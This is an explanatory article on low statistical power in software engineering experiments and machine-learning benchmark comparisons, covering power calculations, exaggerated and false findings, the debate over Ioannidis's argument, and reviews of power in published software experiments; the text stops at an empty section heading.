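# Low statistical power in software engineering and machine-learning studies: how common it is and what it does to published conclusions

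## Statistical power and how it is calculated

Statistical power is the probability that a study gives a statistically significant result when a real effect of a stated size exists. A study has low power when it is too small, or its measurements are too noisy, to reliably detect the difference the researchers are looking for. Psychologists have discussed this problem since the 1960s. It also arises when software engineers test a tool on a group of developers, and when machine-learning researchers compare two systems on a set of test questions. Low power makes studies miss real effects. It also makes significant results less trustworthy, because they tend to exaggerate the effect and are more often false.

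### Hypothesis tests, errors and effect size

Suppose a company wants to know whether a new debugging tool saves time. It randomly assigns fifteen developers to fix a bug with the tool and fifteen to fix the same bug without it. The group with the tool finishes eight minutes sooner on average. Some gap would probably have appeared even if the tool had no effect, because developers differ in speed and chance may have put more of the faster ones in one group.

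A hypothesis test starts from the assumption that the tool has no effect, called the null hypothesis. The researchers then calculate the p-value, the probability that chance alone would produce a difference at least as large as the one they observed. If the p-value is below a threshold they set in advance, they reject the null hypothesis and call the result statistically significant. This threshold is called the significance level and is usually 5%.

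A false positive, or Type I error, is a significant result where no effect exists. The significance level sets how often this happens, so at 5%, about one in twenty tests of tools that have no effect will come out significant. A false negative, or Type II error, is a non-significant result where an effect does exist. Power is one minus the probability of a false negative, so the usual target of 80% power leaves a one-in-five chance of missing a real effect.

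Power depends on the size of the effect, so a figure for power means nothing until someone states an effect size. A tool that halves the time a task takes is easier to detect than one that saves thirty seconds. Researchers can state the effect in natural units, such as minutes or percentage points, or divide it by the standard deviation (the typical spread between individuals) to get Cohen's d. If developers' times on this bug have a standard deviation of 20 minutes, a saving of 10 minutes is d = 0.5. The psychologist Jacob Cohen proposed conventional values of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 for small, medium and large differences between two groups. In *A Power Primer*, he tabulated the sample sizes that give 80% power for each, since researchers seemed to neglect power analysis partly because the standard material was hard to use. These values are only conventions, and nobody knows the true effect beforehand.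 MRC CBU's *Sample sizes for testing differences in an unpaired t-test* lists a different sample size for every effect size, so the same group of developers can be large enough to detect one effect and far too small to detect another.

### What fifteen people per group can detect

Sample size affects power through the standard error, which is how much an estimate would typically vary if the researchers repeated the study with new participants. For the difference in means between two groups of n people each, the standard error is σ√(2/n), where σ is the standard deviation within each group. In the debugging experiment, that is 20 × √(2/15), or 7.3 minutes.

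With thirty people, a gap is significant at the 5% level if it exceeds about 2.05 standard errors, which here is 15 minutes. If the tool really saves 10 minutes, repeated experiments would give gaps scattered around 10 minutes with a standard error of 7.3, and only about 26% of them would reach 15. The experiment's power for this medium effect is therefore about 26%, and roughly three out of four teams running it on a tool that works would report no significant difference.

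Each row of the table changes one thing about that experiment and leaves the rest alone.

| Change to the experiment | Power |
|---|---|
| None (15 per group, true saving 10 minutes, standard deviation 20 minutes, 5% level) | 26% |
| 30 developers per group | 48% |
| 64 developers per group | 80% |
| True saving of 20 minutes | 75% |
| Standard deviation of 10 minutes | 75% |
| Significance level of 1% | 10% |

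Doubling the effect raises power as much as halving the noise, because only their ratio matters. Adding developers raises power more slowly. The standard error shrinks with the square root of the sample size, so halving it takes four times as many developers. A stricter significance level reduces false positives but increases false negatives.

Turning the calculation round gives the minimum detectable effect, the smallest true difference that a design would detect with 80% power. MDRC's *Why Estimates Below the Minimum Detectable Effect Can Be Statistically Significant*, an explainer from a social-policy research organisation, derives it with two bell curves. One curve shows the estimates that would occur with no effect; in a large sample, an estimate has to lie 1.96 standard errors from zero to count as significant. The other curve shows the estimates that would occur with a real effect,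 and its centre has to sit far enough to the right that 80% of the curve lies beyond the 1.96 line. On a normal curve, 80% of the area lies above a point 0.84 standard errors below the centre. So the centre must be at 1.96 + 0.84:

minimum detectable effect ≈ 2.8 × standard error

(MDRC's own figure is 2.83.) This holds for a two-sided test at the 5% level, which can detect a difference in either direction.

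For the debugging experiment, the rule gives a detectable saving of 2.8 × 7.3, or about 20 minutes (d = 1), which is twice what Cohen's convention calls medium. Detecting a 10-minute saving would require a standard error of 3.6 minutes, and so about 63 people per group; the exact figure in the MRC CBU table is 64. The same table gives 393 people per group for d = 0.2 and 1,568 for d = 0.1, so halving the effect roughly quadruples the required sample.

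Two misreadings of these numbers are common. The first is to treat "80% power" as a property of the study alone, when it also depends on the size of the effect. An experiment with 64 developers per group that has 80% power to detect a saving of 10 minutes has only about 20% power if the tool really saves 4. A sample-size calculation based on an optimistic guess therefore leads to a study with less power than planned. The second misreading, which MDRC's title refers to, is to assume that an estimate must reach the minimum detectable effect to be significant, when it only has to be 1.96 standard errors from zero. As a rough rule, an estimate at least 70% as large as the minimum detectable effect will be significant.

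### Two systems on a 500-item benchmark

Machine-learning researchers usually compare systems on a benchmark, which is a fixed set of test items with a rule for scoring the answers. Power is calculated the same way as in a study of people, with items in place of people. For example, a benchmark might have 500 items, each scored right or wrong, and two systems that both get about half of them right.

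If two systems with accuracy near 50% are each tested on a separate set of 500 items, the variance of a single score is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, and the standard error of the difference is √(0.25/500 + 0.25/500), or 3.2 percentage points. Multiplying this by 2.8 gives a minimum detectable effect of about 9 points. Accuracy near 50% is the worst case, and the same calculation for two systems near 90% gives about 5 points.

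In practice both systems nearly always answer the same items, so their results can be compared item by item. This paired comparison is more precise because a lucky draw of easy items helps both systems equally and drops out of the difference. Only the items on which the systems disagree help determine which is better. If they disagree on 15% of 500 items, the variance of the difference per item is about 0.15, the standard error is √(0.15/500), or 1.7 points, and the minimum detectable effect is 4.8 points. That is nearly half the minimum detectable effect without pairing, for the same number of items. Experiments with developers can gain in the same way if each person works under both conditions.

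A disagreement rate of 15% is close to what one study found for closely related systems, but other pairs of models can disagree more often. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compared more than a hundred thousand pairs of language models on many benchmarks. For two models of similar accuracy p, the variance of a paired difference was close to p(1 − p). At 50% accuracy, that implies disagreement on about a quarter of items and a minimum detectable effect of 6.3 points on 500 items. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (2026) compares harnesses (the software around a language model that lets it use tools and work through a task) and reports disagreement on 14% of coding tasks. With 447 tasks, the smallest difference detectable with 80% power was 5.2 points, slightly more than the 5.0 that the 2.8 rule gives.

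Researchers often hope to show improvements smaller than this. In *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility*, Card, Henderson and colleagues (2020) considered a test set of 500 items on which a new model is truly 2 points better than the old one and agrees with it on 90% of items. They simulated the comparison many times and ran a significance test on each result. Power, the share of results that were significant, was about 25%, much the same as for the thirty developers. With 2,000 items it was nearly 80%. Five hundred items would also have been enough if the models had agreed on 97.5% of them, or if the true gain had been 4 points.

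The 2.8 rule relies on the bell curve, so it becomes inaccurate when there are few disagreements. Researchers then use the exact form of McNemar's test, the standard test for paired right-or-wrong scores. It treats each disagreement as a coin toss: if the systems are equally good, each is equally likely to be the one that got the item right. Five disagreements that all favour the same system give a p-value of 2 × (1/2)⁵, or 6.3%, which is not significant. Six give 3.1%, so a significant result needs at least six disagreements. *Beyond Leaderboard Ranks* (2026) examined 48 SWE-bench tasks (repairs to real software projects), where six disagreements in one system's favour amount to a gap of 12.5 points. Because real systems also disagree in both directions, the true gap needed for 80% power was larger, at 20.7 points in simulations for those tasks.

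With very small task sets, 80% power can be impossible to reach. At 14% disagreement and 45 tasks, the 2.8 rule requires a gap of 15.6 points, but two systems that disagree on 14% of tasks cannot differ by more than 14 points. The exact calculation in *What Does a Harness Buy?* also shows that, at this rate of disagreement, no difference reaches 80% power with fewer than 55 tasks, and the highest possible power with 45 tasks is 62%.

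### What the researchers are sampling

A standard error estimates how much a result would vary if the researchers drew new samples, so its value depends on what they would sample again. The debugging experiment samples developers, so its result supports a conclusion about developers like these thirty. It is very weak evidence about other bugs, because all thirty developers fixed the same one.

Researchers evaluating a model on a benchmark might be sampling items, runs of the system, or both. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the items as a random sample from a much larger, unseen population of possible questions, so the 500 questions are used to measure a broader skill. Without that assumption, the result describes only the questions tested. In Wang's example, model A answers 50 of 100 true-or-false questions correctly and model B answers 52. If each model always gives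 the same answers, B's lead on these 100 questions is a fact, so no significance test is needed. But the lead is almost no evidence that B would do better on other questions of the same kind, because the random choice of questions alone moves a score of 50 by about five.

Language models usually do not give the same answer every time, which adds a second source of noise. The variance of a benchmark score is the sum of the variance from the choice of items and the variance from the model's changing answers to each item. Averaging over repeated runs reduces only the variance from changing answers.

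The benchmark of 500 tasks with 15% disagreement shows how much depends on this. Wang found that in paired comparisons the answers usually contribute more noise than the items, so suppose that they account for two-thirds of the variance. The minimum detectable effects are then:

| Runs of each system | Conclusion about these 500 tasks | Conclusion about tasks of this kind |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.0 points | 4.8 points |
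| 10 | 1.3 points | 3.1 points |
| Unlimited | 0 | 2.8 points |

With ten runs each, a true gap of 2 points is comfortably detectable on these tasks but far too small to detect across tasks in general. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) made the same distinction in *New Report*, published in February 2026. NIST defines "benchmark accuracy" as performance on the questions in the benchmark and "generalized accuracy" as performance on the wider universe of similar questions, and warns that two models can differ significantly on one and not on the other.

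Calculations that count only runs belong in the middle column. According to *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026), detecting a 2-point improvement between two AI agents takes nine runs of each, if an agent's score varies between runs with a standard deviation of 1.5 points. This calculation suits readers who want to know which agent scores higher on average on that task set. Most readers of a benchmark result want to know which agent is better at the job, and the calculation can't show that nine runs are enough for that, because every run uses the same tasks. Wang allows exceptions, such as a driving test with public questions or a set of important open problems where the goal is to solve those particular problems.

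Test questions are not always independent observations. A reading-comprehension benchmark may ask a dozen questions about the same passage, and a system that misreads the passage will get several of them wrong. DROP, a benchmark of this type, has nearly ten thousand questions about fewer than six hundred passages. Miller found that the standard error for Anthropic's models on DROP was 1.34 points after allowing for this grouping and 0.44 points without it, so the questions provide much less information than the same number of independent questions would. When a paper claims that one *training method* beats another, the trained models are also a sample, because training the same model again from a different random start would give a somewhat different score. Card and colleagues note that the power calculation should include this variance, but they left it out of their own analysis because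 papers so rarely reported it.

### Why observed power adds nothing

Researchers who get a non-significant result often want to know whether the study was too small. They may be tempted to check by calculating power from the effect that the study itself found. Statisticians call this figure observed power, and some statistical software prints it automatically.

For the debugging experiment, with its observed gap of 8 minutes, the p-value is 0.28 and observed power is just under 20%. Hoenig and Heisey (2001), in *The Abuse of Power*, showed that for any given test observed power is a one-to-one function of the p-value. A p-value of 0.20 always corresponds to observed power of about 25%, 0.05 to about 50% and 0.01 to about 73%. A non-significant result will therefore almost always have low observed power, whatever the sample size, so reporting on this basis that "the effect was not significant,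 but power was low" adds no information.

Observed power also leads to a contradiction, which Hoenig and Heisey call the power approach paradox. Of two non-significant results, the one with the higher observed power has the lower p-value, and therefore the stronger evidence against the null hypothesis. People who rely on observed power draw the opposite conclusion, because they consider a null result more convincing when power was high.

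Observed power is also a poor estimate of the power a study really had. A study with a true power of 80% has an expected result of 2.8 standard errors, but most repetitions of it would land between 0.8 and 4.8. Observed power would range from about 13% to more than 99% across those repetitions, even though the design and the true effect stayed the same.

A confidence interval shows which effects a null result leaves open. For the debugging experiment, the 95% interval runs from a loss of 7 minutes to a saving of 23 minutes, so the tool might be slightly harmful, useless or very good.

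Calculating power after the data are in can be valid if the effect size does not come from the study's own estimate. Gelman and Carlin (2014), in *Beyond Power Calculations*, recommend design calculations both before and after data collection, with an effect size based on outside knowledge. A post on the World Bank's Development Impact blog describes how David McKenzie and Chris Woodruff did this for experiments on business training. They kept the actual sample sizes and standard deviations, supposed that training raised profits by 25% or even 50%, and found that most of the studies had low power to detect such increases. The reviews of software engineering experiments use the same kind of calculation.

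The same post also accepts a minimum detectable effect computed after the study, but Hoenig and Heisey would object to one use of it. Some researchers treat it as a ceiling on the true effect, reasoning that the study would probably have detected anything larger but found no significant effect. Hoenig and Heisey give the example of an estimate of 2 with a standard error of 1.03, which just misses significance. The study had about 97% power to detect a true effect of 4, yet 4 lies inside the 95% confidence interval, so the data do not rule it out. The minimum detectable effect describes how sensitive the design was, so once there is an estimate, the confidence interval is the better guide to the true effect.

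Replication Index's *The Abuse of Hoenig and Heisey* (2016) accepts that observed power is often uninformative for a single test, but objects to citing the 2001 article against every use of observed effect sizes in power calculations. The objection is fair, since the article's proof concerns one test at a time.

A significant result does not show that a study was large enough either, because low-powered studies sometimes reach significance. If 100 teams ran the debugging experiment and the tool saved 10 minutes, about 26 of them would get a significant result. Each of those teams could argue that its sample was large enough because it found the effect. If they calculated observed power to check, they would all get about 50% or more, as always happens when the p-value is below 0.05, even though their true power was 26%.

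## How low power leads to false and exaggerated findings

Low power alone does not imply that a significant result is probably a false positive, although critics of small studies sometimes say so. In a valid test, the significance level alone sets the false-positive rate, so it is the same 5% with thirty developers as with three thousand. Yet Menzies and Shepperd (2018), in *"Bad Smells" in Software Analytics Papers*, a guide to warning signs in research on software data, write that when a study has low power it is "extremely probable that the effect is a false positive".

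Low power reduces the number of real effects that researchers detect but not the number of false positives, so false positives make up a larger share of the significant results. *Statistical significance does not imply a real effect*, an article on education research, illustrates this with two researchers who compare two kinds of clinical exam. One has 64 medical residents per group and the other has 11. Both have a 5% chance of a false positive, but the first has 80% power to detect a medium difference and the second only about 20%.

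### The share of significant results that are false

Suppose researchers test 1,000 ideas at the 5% level, and 100 of them are true. The 900 false ideas produce 45 false positives on average. With 80% power, the true ideas produce 80 significant results, so 45 of the 125 significant results (36%) are false. With 30% power, the true ideas produce only 30 significant results, so 45 of the 75 (60%) are false. Dingledine (2018) uses this case in *Why Is It so Hard to Do Good Science?* to correct the belief that a result significant at the 5% level has a 95% chance of being right.

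The positive predictive value, the share of significant results that reflect real effects, is 64% at the higher power and 40% at the lower. If π is the share of tested ideas that are true, the general formula is:

positive predictive value = (power × π) / (power × π + significance level × (1 − π))

In *Why Most Published Research Findings Are False*, Ioannidis (2005) made this calculation famous by using it to argue that most claimed findings in biomedical research are false. He used R, the number of true ideas for every false one, in place of π. A significant result is more likely to be true than false if power × R exceeds the significance level. In the example, R is 1/9, so power has to exceed 45%.

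In 2013 Button and colleagues used the same reasoning to question the reliability of neuroscience. They calculated the power of studies in 49 meta-analyses, taking each meta-analysis's pooled estimate as the true effect, and found a median of 21%. In *Power-up*, Nord, Valton and colleagues (2017) repeated the calculation for all 730 individual studies and found a similar median, 23%. But power varied greatly between subfields, from a median of 11% for studies linking particular genes to disorders to 50% for psychology. If 10% of tested ideas were true in both subfields, about 80% of significant results would be false in the genetic studies and about 47% in psychology. The median for a whole discipline is therefore a poor guide to any particular study.

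Replicating significant findings quickly reduces the share that are false. If researchers repeat all 75 significant studies from the low-power example, again with 30% power, about 9 of the 30 true findings and 2 of the 45 false ones will be significant again, which lowers the share that are false from 60% to about 20%. Moonesinghe, Khoury and Janssens (2007) make this case for replication in *Most Published Research Findings Are False*. They also cite a survey of reported links between gene variants and common diseases, in which only 6 of the 166 links studied at least three times replicated consistently.

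### Exaggerated estimates and wrong signs

Even when the effect is real, a significant estimate from a low-powered study is usually too large. Gelman and Carlin measure this by imagining a study repeated many times with the same design and keeping only the significant results. The exaggeration ratio, or Type M (magnitude) error, is the average size of the significant estimates divided by the true effect. The Type S (sign) error is the share of them that point in the wrong direction.

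When the true effect equals one standard error, a study has 17% power. Only estimates beyond 1.96 standard errors are significant, so every significant estimate is at least about twice the size of the true effect. Significant estimates average 2.5 times the true effect, and about 1% of them have the wrong sign. At 80% power, they average 1.12 times the true effect and almost never have the wrong sign.

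In the debugging experiment, the 26 teams in 100 that get a significant result will report an average saving of about 19 minutes, although the tool saves only 10. No team has done anything wrong, and the average over all 100 teams would be close to 10 minutes.

In *Statistically significant results from low-power analyses*, Jaksic, Perneger and Combescure (2026) simulated comparisons of two groups with a true effect of d = 0.5 and examined the significant results.

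| Power | Average estimate ÷ true effect | Wrong sign | Correct-sign estimates within 25% of the truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.86 | 5.5% | 0.4% |
| 20% | 2.12 | 0.5% | 0.6% |
| 30% | 1.78 | 0.1% | 4% |
| 50% | 1.41 | under 0.1% | 37% |
| 80% | 1.13 | 0% | 65% |

Small studies therefore often have low enough power for exaggeration to be a problem, but sign errors are rare unless power is extremely low. The last column shows that at 30% power or less, a significant estimate is almost never close to the truth.

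The ratios in the table keep the sign of each estimate, so wrong-sign results pull the average down. Jaksic and colleagues prefer this to the exaggeration ratio, which ignores signs. At 10% power and d = 0.2, the exaggeration ratio is about 3.5, but the same calculation on all estimates, significant or not, gives 1.4 instead of 1. Part of the 3.5 therefore comes from ignoring signs, not from selecting significant results. At 30% power and above, the two measures nearly agree.

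These errors can occur even with a large sample if the effect is tiny. Gelman and Carlin examined a survey of 2,972 people in which the most attractive parents had 56% girls among their first-born children, compared with 48% for other parents. This 8-percentage-point difference was significant (p = 0.015), with a standard error of 3.3 points. But earlier research on birth ratios had mostly found differences of about 1 point or less. If the true difference were 1 point, a significant result from this survey would have the wrong sign 19% of the time and would exaggerate the difference eightfold on average.

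Small samples can also exaggerate differences between AI systems. Card and colleagues imagine a test of two dialogue systems where 65% of the population prefers system B. With 100 raters, more than 80% of such tests would be significant, but with 25 raters only about 30% would. In the smaller test, at least 18 raters (72%) have to choose B for the result to be significant, so every significant result in B's favour overstates the preference, and the average among them is 76%.

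### How selection distorts a literature

These errors are more common in the published literature if researchers and journals favor significant results. If only the 26 successful debugging teams publish, a meta-analysis would estimate a saving of about 19 minutes, with a narrow confidence interval that excludes the true value of 10. Pooling more such studies would make the estimate more precise but would not remove the bias.

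Exaggerated estimates also lead to more low-powered studies. A team that plans its experiment around the published saving of 19 minutes will calculate that it needs about 19 developers per group for 80% power. Since the true saving is 10 minutes, the experiment's actual power will be about 32%.

Testing several outcomes adds false positives. If a tool has no effect and researchers measure five independent outcomes, the chance that at least one is significant is 1 − 0.95⁵, or 23%. In the field with 1,000 ideas, this would raise the number of false positives from 45 to about 200. The chance of detecting a true idea rises too. But even if true ideas affected all five outcomes, about 71% of the ideas with a significant result would be false at 30% power, compared with 60% for a single outcome. The increase is smaller when outcomes are measured on the same people, because they usually move together.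 *"Bad Smells"* describes a fictitious paper with 500 tests, 40 of them significant, and Menzies and Shepperd write that random data would produce that many. The expected number is 25, but the warning still applies because a reader cannot tell which of the 40 are real.

*Type I error rates are not usually inflated* (2024) disputes that such practices usually raise the relevant error rate. Each of the five tests still has a 5% error rate for its own hypothesis. The relevant rate is 23% when researchers would have claimed that the tool works if any of the five outcomes had been significant.

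Ioannidis combines selective reporting, flexible analysis and similar practices into one quantity, u, the share of otherwise non-significant results that are reported as findings because of researcher bias. If u is 10% in the field with 1,000 ideas, the false positives rise from 45 to about 130. The share of findings that are false becomes 78% at 30% power and 61% at 80% power. A modest amount of bias can therefore make about as large a share of findings false in a well-powered field as low power does in an unbiased one.

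Machine-learning researchers can exaggerate an improvement without any significance test by trying several versions of a system and reporting the best score. Suppose ten versions are all exactly as good as the baseline, and scores vary independently between runs with a standard deviation of 1.5 points. The best of the ten will score 2.3 points above its true level on average and has a 10 in 11 chance of beating a single run of the baseline. If the researchers ran the winner and the baseline again, the expected gap would be zero. In 2005, Ioannidis cited artificial intelligence as an example of a field where methods were still experimental and researchers reported only the "best" results.

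It is harder to show how much selection has happened in a particular literature. One common check is whether smaller studies report larger effects, as they would if small studies were published only when they found something large. Card and colleagues applied this check to comparisons based on human ratings in papers from a 2019 conference on language processing. Smaller studies did tend to report slightly larger effects, but the trend was not significant (p = 0.32), so the check neither established publication bias nor ruled it out.

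### What a non-significant result means

A non-significant result from a small study is only weak evidence that there is no effect, though readers often conclude there is none. The debugging experiment gives a non-significant result 95% of the time if the tool is useless and 74% of the time if it saves 10 minutes. Someone who thought these two possibilities equally likely beforehand should raise the chance that the tool is useless only from 50% to 56% after such a result. With 64 developers per group, the same result would raise it to 83%.

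Low power also makes studies appear to contradict each other. If two teams run the fifteen-per-group experiment on a tool that saves 10 minutes, there is a 38% chance that only one gets a significant result and a 7% chance that both do. Menzies and Shepperd describe many cases in software prediction research where studies reached opposite conclusions. Low power could explain some of these conflicts even if the projects and methods did not differ.

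### How much depends on the assumptions

The percentages of false findings depend heavily on the share of tested ideas that are true, which researchers rarely know. This table shows the formula's results at the 5% significance level, assuming no bias.

| Tested ideas that are true | False findings at 30% power | False findings at 80% power |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 94% | 86% |
| 10% | 60% | 36% |
| 40% | 20% | 9% |
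| 70% | 7% | 3% |

Low power increases the share of false findings in every row of the table. But significant results are more reliable in a field that tests mostly true hypotheses with 30% power than in one that tests unlikely hypotheses with 80% power. Any estimate of how many software engineering findings are wrong therefore also depends on the share of tested hypotheses that are true, so low power alone is not enough to conclude that most findings in a field are false.

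The statistician Soric proposed a limit on the share of significant findings that are false, which can be calculated without guessing how many ideas are true. Replication Index explains that if 21% of all the tests in a field are significant, at most 20% of the significant ones can be false, because tests of false ideas are significant only 5% of the time. Power is a different percentage, the share of real effects that researchers detect, so this limit is consistent with the formula, which gives 68% false findings at 21% power when 10% of ideas are true. In the field with 1,000 ideas and 30% power, only 7.5% of all tests are significant, and Soric's limit is 65%, just above the actual 60%. Using the limit requires knowing how many tests researchers ran, including those they never published.

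Goodman and Greenland (2007), in *Why Most Published Research Findings Are False: Problems in the Analysis*, agree that more claims are false than many people suspect, but they call Ioannidis's proof partly circular. In his article, the only study types that reached a positive predictive value of 50% were those he had assumed to have at least an even chance of being right beforehand. They attribute this to his bias term, which greatly weakens the evidence even at 10%, and to his treating every significant result as if it only met the 5% threshold.

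The objection about the threshold matters a lot for single findings. In the field with 1,000 ideas, if studies had 30% power at the 5% level, about 22% of results with a p-value of 0.001 or less would be false, compared with 60% of all significant results. With 80% power, about 3% of results with such low p-values would be false. A very low p-value from a small study is therefore much better evidence than a p-value of 0.04, provided that the researchers did not select it from many tests. The low p-value does not make the estimate more accurate, because a stricter threshold selects even more exaggerated estimates.

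Ioannidis (2007), in *Author's Reply to Goodman and Greenland*, answered that the formulas work with any threshold, that many published p-values in observational research do lie between 0.01 and 0.05, and that most findings outside large randomised trials would probably have a positive predictive value below 50% even without bias. He also defended the bias term, u, because studies had found strong bias in many kinds of research. In the model, as sample sizes grow and both kinds of chance error shrink, the positive predictive value approaches 1 − u/(R + u). With u at 10% and one true idea in ten, the limit is 53%, so larger samples cannot make up for bias. The dispute about the bias term is therefore an empirical one about how large u is in a given field.

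Ioannidis had also argued that findings on popular research topics are less likely to be true. Goodman and Greenland objected that more studies produce more false positives in total but don't make each study less reliable. Ioannidis replied that his calculation concerned the chance that at least one of several teams reports a significant finding. Both calculations are correct, and which one applies depends on whether all the results are published. If ten teams with 30% power test a true idea, about three will get a significant result. If the idea is false, about one team in twenty will. Readers can usually tell the two cases apart if they see all ten results, but not if they see only a single significant one.

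Another weakness of the model is that it treats every idea as either true, with one fixed effect size, or false, with an effect of exactly zero. In practice, a new tool will probably change developers' speed at least slightly. *Are most published research findings false in a continuous universe?* (Neves, Tan and Amaral, 2022) instead used several continuous distributions of effect sizes and counted an idea as true if its effect was larger than d = 0.5. The study simulated 5,000 published findings for each of Ioannidis's scenarios. For well-run trials with adequate power, the positive predictive value fell from 85% to 76% when most effects were small. For small early trials with 20% power, it stayed between 22% and 25%.

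Ioannidis's main conclusion therefore did not depend on dividing effects into true and false, but it did depend on other assumptions that Neves and colleagues kept and called pessimistic. These were that researchers publish only significant results, ignore effect sizes when deciding what to publish, and never replicate. The simulations also showed that high power has a drawback, because large studies detect effects too small to matter, and these count as false findings if researchers look only at significance.

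Statisticians also disagree about whether exaggeration and sign errors are useful measures. Lakens and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Type S and Type M Errors*, argue that these calculations are less helpful for designing and interpreting studies than their popularity suggests. They recommend reporting the critical effect size, which is the smallest estimate that would be significant. It is 15 minutes for the debugging experiment, and calculating it doesn't require guessing the true effect. Gelman's reply appears in a blog post by the psychologist Daniël Lakens, *Type S and M errors as a “rhetorical tool”* (2025). Gelman still recommends the measures to others, but he seldom uses them in his own applied work because he rarely selects results by significance. He also considers Ioannidis's assumptions very strong, though he finds the logic clear. Neither side disputes that selecting significant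 results from low-powered studies exaggerates effects.

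## Reviews of power in published software engineering experiments

The most thorough measurement of power in software engineering covers experiments published between 1993 and 2002. *A systematic review of statistical power in software engineering experiments* (Dybå, Kampenes and Sjøberg, 2006) screened 5,453 papers from nine journals and three conferences and calculated the power of the main tests in 92 controlled experiments. On average, these tests had a 36% chance of detecting a medium effect. Later reviews have looked at sample sizes, statistical methods and reporting, but nobody appears to have repeated the power calculation on newer experiments.

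### The 2006 review

Of the 5,453 papers, 103 reported a controlled experiment, in which people or teams carried out software tasks so that researchers could compare methods, tools or languages. *A systematic review of effect size in software engineering experiments* (Kampenes, Dybå and colleagues, 2007) found 113 experiments in these papers. The reviewers excluded 14 that had no significance test and seven in which they could not match the results to the hypotheses, which left 92 experiments from 78 papers. Some papers reported many tests (one had 74), so the reviewers kept only the 459 that addressed the experiments' main questions.

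Dybå and colleagues calculated each test's power, the probability of a significant result given its sample size, for true effects that were small, medium or large by Cohen's conventions. These effect sizes did not come from the studies' own results, so the figures are not observed power. Mean power was 11% for a small effect, 36% for a medium one and 63% for a large one. Only 6% of the tests reached 80% power for a medium effect, and only 12 of the 78 papers discussed power. Average power was also lower than in the neighbouring field of information systems, where it had improved over time.

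These averages are about what we would expect from the sample sizes. The median test had 34 observations, slightly more than the thirty developers in the debugging experiment. A comparison of two groups of 17 people has power of 9%, 29% and 62% for the three effect sizes.

Software experiments often collect several results from each participant, and the review counted each result as a separate observation. This can make the calculated power too high or too low, depending on what the repeated results are for. The table gives the power of 34 observations to detect a medium effect (d = 0.5), assuming a correlation of 0.5 between two results from the same person.

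| Where the 34 observations come from | Power |
|---|---|
| 34 people, 17 under each condition | 29% |
| 17 people with two results each, both under the same condition | 20% |
| 17 people with two results each, one under each condition, compared as pairs | 49% |

A calculation that treats all 34 results as coming from different people gives 29% power for every design. That is too high for the second design, because a person's second result partly repeats the first. It is too low for the third, because comparing people with themselves removes the differences in skill between them. Kampenes and colleagues found that only about a fifth of the tests used a method for paired or repeated results, so correcting this underestimate is unlikely to raise the average power for a medium effect far above 36%.

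The choice of Cohen's conventions matters more, because the 36% figure understates power if software engineering effects are usually larger than medium and overstates it if they are usually smaller.

### Which of the three figures is realistic

The papers gave enough information for Kampenes and colleagues to calculate 284 standardised effect sizes from 64 of the 92 experiments. They used Hedges' g, a version of Cohen's d corrected for small samples. The median was 0.60 and the mean 0.81. About 42% of the effects were 0.5 or smaller, and 32% were larger than 1.

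Taken at face value, the typical effect is slightly larger than Cohen's medium. A two-group test with 34 observations has about 40% power to detect an effect of 0.6, so the 2006 review's figure for medium effects would be close to right for a typical test. The share of significant results gives a similar estimate. Of the 429 main tests that Kampenes and colleagues analysed, 212 (49%) were significant by the papers' own criteria. If researchers had reported every test without bias, the average chance of a significant result would have been about 49%, which lies between the review's figures for medium and large effects.

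The true effects are probably smaller than the reported ones, partly because researchers and journals may favour significant results, which exaggerate effects when power is low. If every true effect were 0.4 and every test compared two groups of 17, power would be about 20%, and the significant estimates would average more than twice the true effect. If three-quarters of the non-significant results then went unpublished, about half of the published results would be significant, as in the review, and the average published estimate would be a little under 0.6. This example assumes that many results are missing, but milder selection would also push the estimates upwards.

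A second reason is that Kampenes and colleagues ignored the direction of each effect. This was sensible because they wanted to know about size, but it means that chance differences in opposite directions no longer cancel out. If a treatment had no effect, experiments with 17 people per group would still produce a median g of 0.23. The smallest third of the effects in the review had a median of 0.17, so many of them are no larger than chance alone would produce. Ignoring direction inflates small effects a lot and has little influence on large ones.

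The missing effects are a third reason. For tests that compared two conditions, the papers contained enough information to calculate an effect size for 64% of the parametric tests (those that assume a particular distribution, usually the normal one) but only 33% of the non-parametric ones. For tests that compared more than two conditions, the figure was 31% overall. Researchers gave the effect in natural units, such as minutes or percentages, for 18% of the significant tests but only 4% of the others. If they were equally selective about reporting means and standard deviations, the 284 effects would overrepresent the large ones.

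A later group of papers gives some idea of the results to expect when reporting is less selective. Kitchenham, Madeyski and Brereton (2019), in *Problems with Statistical Practice in Human-Centric Software Engineering Experiments*, examined 13 papers that each reported a family of experiments, meaning several related experiments on the same question. They found no sign of omitted non-significant results, and 50 of the 130 hypothesis tests (38%) were significant, compared with 49% in the older and broader set. Selection need not explain the whole gap, because the two sets differ in topics and designs, but 38% is close to the 2006 estimate of power for a medium effect.

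Kampenes and colleagues found nearly the same distribution of effects in 475 psychotherapy studies as in software engineering experiments, and they took this as a sign that Cohen's conventions suit software engineering too. The software engineering effects could still be exaggerated, because psychotherapy researchers may also have published their larger effects more often. The medium effect was smaller, 0.45, among 102 averages from meta-analyses of psychological, educational and behavioural treatments. Kampenes and colleagues attributed the difference to averaging, which removes extreme values.

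The 36% figure is therefore the most realistic of the three for a typical test, and the true power may well be lower. With an effect of 0.4, it would be around 20%. The 63% figure would apply only if most of the methods and tools studied had large effects, and the evidence for such effects comes from the estimates that low power is most likely to exaggerate.

Kampenes and colleagues suggest the table of effects in their 2007 review as a guide and write that there is a 58% likelihood that g will be larger than 0.5. However, 58% is the share of estimates above 0.5, and the share of true effects is probably lower. A team that plans an experiment around the review's median effect of 0.6 will recruit about 45 people per group to get 80% power. If the true effect is 0.4, the experiment will have 47% power.

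Kampenes and colleagues discuss an experiment that also had low power. It had 13 participants, compared two ways of designing software, and found a non-significant effect size of 0.7. They argue that the effect size makes the result look more important than the significance test alone would suggest, and they note that 80% power would have required 56 people, even at a 10% significance level. But with groups of six or seven people, the 90% confidence interval runs from roughly −0.3 to 1.7, so the result is consistent with anything from a slight advantage for the second design method to a very large advantage for the first.

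Unless researchers state the smallest effect that would matter in practice, readers can judge whether an experiment could have detected an effect of a conventional size, but not whether it was large enough for its purpose. Only 29% of the 92 experiments reported any effect size, and none discussed the practical importance of an effect in context. A few compared their effect sizes with Cohen's categories, and one paper treated effects of at least 0.6 standard deviations as important.

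### Planning and sample sizes in later experiments

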